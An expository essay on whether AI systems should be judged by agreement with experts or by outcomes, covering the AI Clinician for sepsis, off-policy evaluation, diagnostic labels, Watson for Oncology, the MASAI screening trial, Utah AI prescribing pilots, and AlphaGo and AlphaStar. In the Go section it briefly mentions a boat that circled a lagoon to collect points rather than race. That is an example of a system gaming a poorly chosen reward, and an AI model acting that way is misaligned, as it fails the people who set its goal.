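5. They set a reward of 100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died. The system then worked out which combination in each state led to the highest expected reward.

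The system never treated anyone during training. All its trial and error took place inside the table of counts from step 4.

Komorowski and colleagues then compared the AI Clinician's advice with what doctors had done in 79,073 stays at 128 other hospitals. On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, and its advice would have put patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and that of the AI Clinician at 84.5.

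### Estimating a policy that nobody followed

A figure like 84.5 comes from *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of decisions made under one policy to estimate how well another would do. In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients who each need one decision, doctors give fluids to 80, of whom 60 survive, and a vasopressor to the other 20, of whom 18 survive. A system that always chooses the vasopressor gets an estimated survival rate of 90%, against 78% for the doctors. But the 90% comes from only 20 patients. It is also misleading if doctors chose the vasopressor for patients who were likely to live anyway, a problem known as *confounding*.

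Real treatment involves many decisions, so the useful records run out quickly. If a fixed policy agrees with doctors at 60% of decisions, and each decision is independent, the share of patients whose doctors happen to follow it ten times in a row is

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 6 in 1,000. Over the 18 steps in a full 72 hours, it is 1 in 10,000. All the other patients received something different at some point, and nobody knows how they would have fared otherwise.

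Komorowski and colleagues used a method called weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to the patients whose treatment best matched the new policy. At each step $t$, it divides the probability that the system would choose the recorded treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$ by the probability that doctors would. Multiplying these ratios gives the patient's weight $w_i$, and the policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards $R_i$:

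$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{system}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A single disagreement would reduce a patient's weight to zero, so the researchers treated the system as if it followed its own advice only 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other options. Patients whose doctors disagreed with the system then stay in the calculation but still hardly affect the answer. If doctors choose the advised combination half the time, a patient who gets it has a ratio of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If they choose some other combination a quarter of the time, a patient who gets that one has a ratio of about 0.0004/0.25, or 0.0017, which is roughly 1,200 times smaller.

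The estimate of 84.5 is suspiciously high. The system discounts rewards by 1% per step, so a patient who survives after a full 72 hours of records scores only about 84. The AI Clinician scored about as well as if nearly everyone had lived, although 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Better doses of two treatments could hardly have saved almost all of those who died. A likelier explanation is that the estimate gave most of its weight to a small number of survivors.

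The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the advice, and rose as doses moved away from it. Confounding could produce the same pattern, since very sick patients tend to need unusual doses. The measure was also crude, because a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. The researchers pointed this out the following year.

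### The dispute of 2019

That admission came in a reply to critics. For comparison, Komorowski's team had also scored a policy of never giving either treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, had noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model the team built. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or with the way of scoring it.

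Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-treatment policy's score counts only patients who received neither treatment, and these are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias cannot explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressors than doctors give.

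Their explanation is correct, but it supports the critics, because it means the method can rank an absurd policy above the doctors. A policy that recommends more drugs is open to the same bias, which depends on which patients' treatment happened to match the advice, whatever that advice is. The objection shows that a high score is poor evidence that the AI Clinician's advice is good, though it does not show that the advice is bad.

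Jeter and colleagues' other main piece of evidence was weaker. They did not yet have the original code, so they built their own version and plotted its advice for one patient. It recommended no treatment during hours-long periods when the patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a different model, with one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, so the case was probably unusual. The reply is convincing, because one patient's results in a reconstructed model cannot show what the original system would do.

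The critics blamed the untreated low pressure on a reward based only on survival, under which the system isn't directly rewarded for correcting blood pressure. Here too the reply seems right, since survival is what matters to patients, and in past trials improving short-term measurements sometimes made long-term survival worse. But Jeter and colleagues had a good point about the four-hour steps, because a patient's pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step. The data for that step may then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the system could learn to give the drug to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse".

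### Keeping to what doctors already do

Komorowski and colleagues defended the system's safety by saying that it chooses only among treatments doctors use fairly often. They had excluded any move from one state to another that occurred fewer than five times in the training data. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the advised action more than 5% of the time.

Such a restriction makes doctors' practice a ceiling on what the system can recommend, but not on its results. A system that always picked the best existing option would do better than doctors who pick it only sometimes. The system cannot discover a treatment that no doctor has tried, but that limit seems acceptable for a drug that can kill.

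But the restriction was too loose. In the other 237 states, doctors had taken the advised action 5% of the time or less, and five cases are very few to learn from. Suppose 20% of patients in a state die whatever doctors give them, and doctors have tried ten rare combinations on five patients each. The chance that all five patients on a given combination survive is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is 98%. A system that picks the combination with the highest observed survival rate will then usually pick one that did well by chance.

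Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, found advice that fits this pattern. Unlike Jeter's group, they rebuilt the AI Clinician from its developers' published code. They looked for states where the advice was much more aggressive than usual care and had a doctor on the team read the patients' notes. One state appeared 632 times in the training data. Doctors had most often given 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The system recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial dose of vasopressor, a combination doctors had chosen six times.

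One of the patients in that state was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors were gently removing fluid from her body, and she later went home in good condition. Following the advice would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. When the researchers simulated her treatment with the system's own model, it often predicted that she would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors, sometimes within four hours, which no doctor would allow. The model also predicted survival in every simulation for another patient, who died with advanced lung cancer.

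The two cases show that the five-case rule allowed advice with almost no support, and that reading individual records can reveal errors that are hidden in an average. Because the cases were chosen for their strangeness, they cannot show how often the AI Clinician is wrong.

A stricter approach is to penalise a system during training for departing from doctors' choices, much as the KL penalty kept the hybrid driver close to human driving. *Black Box to Bedside* did something similar with a sepsis system and raised its agreement with doctors from 23.1% to 90.6% without lowering its estimated value. If decisions were independent, fewer than one patient in a million would have treatment that matched the original system's advice at all ten of ten decisions, compared with 37 in 100 for the restricted system. The restricted system's score is therefore far more trustworthy, and the original's equal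 score is no good reason to prefer it.

A policy that agrees with doctors 90% of the time can improve on them only in the other 10%. A policy that departs further from practice might gain more, but past records provide less evidence about how well it would work. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the distance between a policy and past practice as "an indicator of how much of the proposed intervention remains untested".

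### Testing for hazardous advice

Researchers can check some advice without guessing what would have happened to the patient. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four choices that experts consider hazardous. They counted how often doctors made each one in the Boston records and how often the AI Clinician would have made it in the same situations.

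| Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it in that situation | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for very low blood pressure | 53.7% | Less often |
| Highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 2.5% | Less often |
| No fluids despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 53.8% | No clear difference |
| Highest fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37.4% | Less often |

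The first row largely resolves Jeter and colleagues' concern about untreated low blood pressure, this time with the developers' own system. The overall difference was small, though, with doctors making 21,489 hazardous choices where the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues, who include three of the system's developers, then retrained it with a penalty for each hazardous choice, which reduced its number to 18,929.

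The finding that doctors did something "hazardous" more than half the time is hard to interpret. Those who left low pressure untreated tended to do so in patients who were otherwise fairly well, so some probably had good reasons that the definition ignores. If so, avoiding these choices is not always an improvement. If the choices really are as dangerous as the experts believe, requiring a system to do only slightly better than doctors sets the floor far too low. Either way, this kind of test can catch known errors, but it cannot show that an unfamiliar treatment works.

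### The vasopressin study

Doctors treating septic shock, the severe form of sepsis in which blood pressure stays low despite fluids, usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add another, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) later studied this much narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They used records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to train a system to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin, then tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

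The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Under the rule, the drug would typically have been started four hours after the onset of shock rather than five, and at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute rather than 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' treatment matched the rule. If mortality were otherwise 40%, that would correspond to a mortality of about 35%.

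This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had. The analysis covers one yes-or-no decision instead of 25 combinations, and doctors vary enough in their use of vasopressin to allow real comparisons. The result held across the outside datasets. The researchers also ran their analysis on an outcome that vasopressin could not affect, whether patients died in odd- or even-numbered time blocks, and found no false effect.

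Yet the rule would have started vasopressin in at least 56 of every 100 patients whose doctors never did. Hrishee Vaidya, in the review *OVISS* on the critical-care website The Bottom Line, points out that the training method could choose, without penalty, actions that no doctor had taken in a given situation. The AI Clinician had at least some restriction. Vaidya also questions the reward, which gave one point for each hour survived, added points for better measurements and subtracted 20 for death. On the survival and death points alone, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies there after 44. When the researchers gave all the components other than death equal weight, the system no longer found a policy that scored better than the doctors.

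Confounding also remains possible, because doctors who add vasopressin early may be more attentive in other, unrecorded ways. According to Vaidya, a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it raised the odds of following the rule and the odds of surviving by about 46% each. Such a factor would be fairly strong but not implausible. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin had found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials didn't test this rule's timing, so they don't refute it, but they are a reason to doubt that the benefit is large.

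*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026) shows how easily such a gain can appear. It examines policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, learned from a registry of 129,000 patients. Importance sampling, which reweights patients, was useless because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the actual one, so 1,000 patients provided about as much information as two. Another standard method, which predicts outcomes with a model, found a small improvement that was barely significant (p = 0.048). Adding an intermediate reward made the improvement look much more certain (p = 0.0002), but the researchers attributed it to confounding built into the reward rather than to better treatment.

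The records may also contain little for a system to learn. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models to predict sepsis patients' severity scores 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Including the doctors' doses as an input barely improved the predictions. The models may have failed to use the information, and a dose could affect survival without changing these scores. But if ordinary differences in dose matter so little over 18 hours, it is hard to believe that the AI Clinician could have prevented most deaths by changing doses.

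### What doctors do with unusual advice

All these estimates assume that someone follows the advice, but in practice a doctor would read it first and might catch the errors. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with a system that finds the 100 most similar situations in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. When evaluated by importance sampling, its advice was better than doctors' decisions overall, but in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the advantage disappeared and may have reversed.

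The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 American critical-care doctors. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, without seeing the system's advice.

| Condition | Share of decisions the experts rated best |
|---|---|
| Doctors without advice | 47.1% |
| Doctors shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Doctors shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
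| Doctors shown options to avoid | 42.9% |
| Always following the one recommendation | 31.8% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. When it was poor, they often chose a similar plan, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor. Some said that an unexpected recommendation made them think again about the patient. Doctors who saw a recommendation also did better than doctors without advice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that doctors can limit the damage from bad advice than that the advice helps.

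The doctors also could not reliably tell good advice from bad. Seeing a recommendation raised their likelihood of choosing exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The experts' ratings act as a ceiling, because a better treatment would have counted as a mistake if the experts distrusted it.

### What a trial would have to show

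Only a trial with patients can show whether advice that departs from doctors' practice is an improvement. Komorowski and colleagues called for one in their original paper, and in 2019 they described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Sivaraman and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that existing evaluations had either studied systems' output in isolation or measured whether doctors accept the advice, regardless of its quality.

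The vasopressin rule is a good candidate for a randomized trial because doctors already use the drug and disagree about it. Patients could be assigned at random to the rule or to usual care, with a doctor free to overrule the advice. The trial would have to be large. If mortality is 40% when doctors depart from the rule and 35% when they follow it, and usual care departs from it in 56% of patients, mortality in the two groups would differ by only about 2.8 percentage points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 9,500 patients.

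More unusual advice should pass other checks before a trial. A dose that doctors chose six times in 632 may be a discovery, but researchers should first read those six records and find a medical reason why it might work. They could also run the system in a hospital, recording its advice on current patients without showing it to the staff treating them, and have doctors check that advice for dangerous recommendations. These checks wouldn't prove that the advice saves lives, but they could rule out errors like the one in the heart-surgery case before any patient is exposed to them.

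## Grading diagnosis by doctors' opinions or by patients' outcomes

The AI Clinician learned from whether patients lived or died. Most systems that read medical images learn instead from what a doctor wrote about each image, largely because such records are easy to get. According to slides published by the National Academies, every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but X-rays paired with the patient's own account of pain are much harder to find. The doctor's reading becomes the *label*, the answer that counts as correct in training and testing.

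### How a label becomes a ceiling

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan, and follow-up shows that 100 of them had cancer. A radiologist flagged 90 people, of whom 80 had cancer and 10 did not. Three invented systems read the same scans:

- The copying system always gives the radiologist's answer.
- The sharper system also finds 15 of the 20 cancers the radiologist missed and clears five of the 10 false alarms.
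- The duller system misses 15 of the cancers the radiologist found and adds five false alarms.

| System | Agreement with the radiologist | Errors according to the radiologist's label | Errors according to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 0 | 30 |
| Sharper | 98% | 20 | 10 |
| Duller | 98% | 20 | 50 |

The copying system scores perfectly against the radiologist's labels and the other two score equally badly, even though every "error" the sharper system makes is a correction. If doctors are wrong in a share $e$ of cases and a system disagrees with them in a share $d$, the system's true error rate can be anywhere from $|e-d|$ to $e+d$. Here the range is 1% to 5%, and the agreement rate cannot narrow it further.

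In training, the ceiling is less strict than the table suggests. A system that learns from many radiologists can beat each of them if their mistakes are random, because correct labels on similar scans outweigh one person's lapse. But more of their labels won't correct a mistake they all share, such as ignoring some sign of disease, because the system will learn to make it too.

### Knee pain that radiologists' grades did not explain

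Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade does not measure.

Pierson, Cutler and three colleagues tested this in 2021. They trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, the pain score the patient had reported for that knee. They also trained it to predict radiologists' markings, to steer it towards medically relevant features, but pain was its main target. They used data from 2,877 patients for training and 1,295 others for testing.

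On a scale from 0 to 100, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1. If surgeons used the network's score to decide whose arthritis was severe, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%.

The score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade, so the score is a poor predictor of any one patient's pain. The researchers could not tell which features of the knee it relied on, and they did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

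A harder objection is that neural networks can often detect a patient's race from an X-ray. A score that partly encoded race could account for the racial gap statistically without revealing anything about knees. The network also predicted pain within each racial group, so it had not learned race alone, but that does not show how much of the 43% depends on race. A more informative check used a version trained without any Black patients, which could not have learned that they report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on mixed groups of the same size explained an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. They may have done better because their training data included more kinds of damage, or because they detected race.

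Researchers at Dartmouth Health found that such networks often use other shortcuts, including differences in X-ray equipment or markers of the clinic, and that one could predict the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers tried to block one shortcut, the networks used others. Pierson's team looked for signs of shortcuts and found none, though the Dartmouth results suggest that these checks can miss them.

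The study is good evidence that the standard grade misses something real in the knee. Researchers could not have found this by scoring a network against that grade. The study gives much weaker support for letting the network decide who gets surgery.

### Watson for Oncology and the appeal of agreement

IBM's Watson for Oncology gave doctors a ranked list of cancer treatments for each patient. IBM promoted it by citing how often it "agrees" with specialists. At a hospital in Bangalore, its advice matched that of a panel of cancer doctors in 96% of lung, 93% of rectal and 81% of colon cancer cases. HealthExec reports that at a South Korean hospital, its advice matched a panel's in over 92% of lung cancer cases overall, but in only 80% of stage 3 cases of the most common type of lung cancer.

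In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous summer. According to Healthcare Dive, the slides included "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed these errors to training on a few invented cases and a few specialists' preferences. IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date, and Fortune (2018) reported that no patients were harmed.

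A system can agree with doctors in most cases and still give unsafe advice. At 96% agreement, Watson recommended something else for 40 of every 1,000 patients, and the rate doesn't distinguish a harmless alternative from a dangerous drug. The 80% figure suggests that disagreement was more common in difficult cases, where a wrong choice may matter most.

Agreement could not show a benefit either, because Watson could improve on the panel only where they disagreed, and the score treated all those cases as failures. (A hospital without such specialists might still gain from advice that matches theirs. To show that, IBM would have had to compare Watson with the doctors who actually work there.)

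The standard also changed over time. IBM reports that in a breast cancer study at the Bangalore hospital, Watson matched 73% of the panel's original decisions, made about two years earlier. After the panel reviewed the cases again in light of current science, agreement rose to 90%. If Watson's advice stayed the same, the panel must have changed its mind in at least 17% of cases. Those changes may have been sensible, since treatments improve, but they show how much the "correct answer" depended on when the panel decided.

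### Cancers that appear after a clear scan

In breast screening, *interval cancers* provide a label that does not depend on anyone's reading of the scan. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, and that they tend to be aggressive.

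The choice of label can change whether a system seems to be improving. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the upgrade brought no improvement. A test that used the radiologists' readings as labels would have counted the top scores given to interval cancers as false alarms.

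Not every interval cancer was missed through a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. In 82 cases, the radiologists saw nothing suspicious even in hindsight.

The Swedish MASAI trial used interval cancers as its main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two screening groups in equal proportions. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the older version of the same program first scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists in this group.

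The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the group sizes are from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
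|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested non-inferiority with a margin of 20%, meaning that the researchers would accept up to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. The observed interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed narrowly, and it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes zero difference. A press release reproduced by ecancer nevertheless says that AI "reduces the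 rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55} = 80.5\%$$

Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if none of them would ever have caused harm. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have come to light at a later screening, after the two years, or never. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, as the European panel says, but some cancers that would never have caused harm also fit that description. Results from later screening rounds would help to distinguish these from cancers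 that were found early, which should be missing from those rounds.

MASAI gives a health service good grounds for replacing some second readings with AI. It does not show how well the program would perform on its own, because radiologists still decided which women to call back. A cancer that the program marked and the radiologist dismissed would still have gone undetected.

### Language models in the clinic

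Advice from a language model is harder to test in this way, because an ordinary consultation is often not followed by an event as clear as an interval cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI flags something in an image.

Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics that Penda runs in Kenya. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their decisions and warned of possible mistakes, and others did not. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the model, but patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

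The improvement may still have been real. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does, so even a reduction in errors would hardly change the average outcome. The reviewing doctors could detect smaller improvements, but only those they recognised as improvements. A trial in patients with more serious illnesses, where errors are more likely to affect recovery, would be a better test of benefit.

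### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Regulators already have to decide how much weight to give to doctors' agreement. In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe oral drugs.

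ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how physician review loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

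Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. The state's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), says it is not an endorsement and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises the question whether the system needs federal approval as a medical device, which a state cannot waive.

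A reviewing physician can catch a rash that is not acne, a case too severe for a cream, or a treatment that conflicts with the patient's form. The physician is much less likely to catch anything missing from both the photograph and the form, because the AI system and the physician have the same information. If a patient does not mention that she is pregnant, for instance, both may approve a cream she should avoid. Reviewers may also lean towards advice they have already seen, as doctors did in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues.

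The early stages include too few patients to reliably reveal rare errors. If the system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 prescriptions, and each patient gets one prescription, the chance of seeing at least one such error is about 10% in the first 100 patients and 45% in 600. Reaching the third stage without an incident would therefore show that dangerous errors are not common, but not that they are rare. The weekly samples can add evidence if they are large enough and a physician would recognise the error.

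In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend an earlier pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Hooper Lundy also reports that the incidents had been rated "minor-to-moderate" risks at worst in a comparison with supervising clinicians' decisions. The pilot's required measures include physician review, patient satisfaction and the speed of renewal, according to the National Law Review. None of these three shows whether a patient's blood pressure or diabetes stayed under control.

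For mild acne, agreement with doctors is a reasonable floor. The creams are familiar, mistakes are usually reversible, and the system is meant to reproduce ordinary care for people who might otherwise go without. Agreement doesn't show whether patients' skin improves, but that would be easy to measure. Nolla's app already collects photographs, so the company could ask patients for another after three months, along with a report of any side effects. Dermatologists could then compare the results with those of patients who saw a doctor, without knowing which group each patient was in.

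## Competitive games: what machines gained by ignoring human play

Games offer the clearest evidence of what a system gains by departing from human practice, because a program can test a strange move millions of times, which a hospital could not do with a strange treatment. Much of this evidence comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

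### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo started from human games. One neural network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play. Another learned to predict the winner, and a search program used both networks to look ahead. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A later version, AlphaGo Master, also started from human games and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

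AlphaGo Zero saw no human games at all. Silver and colleagues started it with random moves and had it repeat a cycle:

1. In each position, the network gives every move a probability, $p$, and predicts the result, $v$, from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).
2. A search explores 1,600 continuations, concentrating on promising ones, and produces better probabilities, $\pi$.
3. The program chooses moves using $\pi$, for both sides, until the game ends with a result $z$.
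4. Training adjusts the network to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$.

Apart from a term that keeps the network's parameters small, training minimises

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

where the sum runs over all possible moves $a$. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target in the next round.

For comparison, the researchers trained an imitator with the same network design on amateurs' games. They used nearly the same formula, but put the move a person had played in place of $\pi$. The imitator's target therefore never improves. They then tested the networks, without any search, on professionals' games:

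| Network | Professional's move ranked first | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger version, after 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The model trained to imitate human play was best at predicting people's moves, but AlphaGo Zero was already beating it after a day of training. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting which professional would win a game, a task on which calling every game even would give an error of 0.25.

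Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. The table suggests he was too harsh, since a network that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several standard corner sequences before settling on variations people had not known.

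### How much the human games had cost

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Satinder Singh's conclusion that such systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

The 100–0 score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the design separately, on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. It was worth roughly 1,200 points. The final ratings were:

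| Program | Started from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 version | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master is the fairer comparison, since it had the same design and training method as AlphaGo Zero. The gap of 327 points implies that AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of their games, and it won 89 out of 100. Even this gap may not be due entirely to the human games, because Master also used some hand-designed features.

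AlphaGo Master started from human games but surpassed human level because it then learned from game results. Removing the human games from training made the program, which was already superhuman, somewhat stronger.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was so odd that the commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, thought someone had relayed it wrongly, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). Google put the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became the standard example of a machine discovering something experts had missed.

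Redmond's first reaction shows that an expert's surprise reveals little about a move's quality. A grader who judged moves on sight might well have marked this one as a mistake. But the move did not win the game by itself. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. A low probability also doesn't mean that people can't find a move. Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 to Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

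### When a program can do without human examples

Several features of Go make human examples unnecessary:

- The rules are exact, so a simulated game is a real game. AlphaGo Zero's longer training run used 29 million of them.
- The winner is clear, and winning is what the designers want. The boat that circled a lagoon was also playing a game, but its points were a poor measure of racing.
- A copy of the program is always an opponent of the right strength.
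- The players are rivals, so neither has to understand the other's plans. Hanabi and Diplomacy, where players need each other's cooperation, are different.
- A beginner can stumble on something useful. There are at most 362 options per turn, and even random games end with a winner.

The video game StarCraft II lacks the last feature. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the other's base, seeing only part of what the opponent is doing. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose among about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, thousands of times per game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why trial and error alone fails. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops does worse when it first tries aircraft, so it stops using them before it learns to use them well.

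DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II first on 971,000 human games and then by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for differing from the human-trained version. In a simplified test, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, and imitation alone reached 936. A version without human data reached only 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. A program with more computing power might manage without human games, but in this test fixed rules and a clear winner were not enough to replace them.

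### The argument over AlphaStar's speed

In December 2018 AlphaStar won five games against the professional TLO, who was not playing his usual race (one of the game's three armies), and five against MaNa, who was playing his. DeepMind said it had limited the program to human speed. AlphaStar averaged 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*.

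Many players objected that AlphaStar's average speed hid the bursts that decided battles. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what each player was doing at top speed. MaNa's fastest moments came early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in combat. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second burst at nearly 500 actions per minute or more, with no misplaced clicks. It could also view the whole map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera.

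This objection held up. Korzekwa concludes that the speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the result, though he doubts anyone can say exactly how much. One critic, Pietikäinen, offered a plausible guess that imitation had caused the problem. According to Boing Boing, he thought AlphaStar had copied people's habit of pointless clicking, so DeepMind had to set the speed limit high enough to allow for it.

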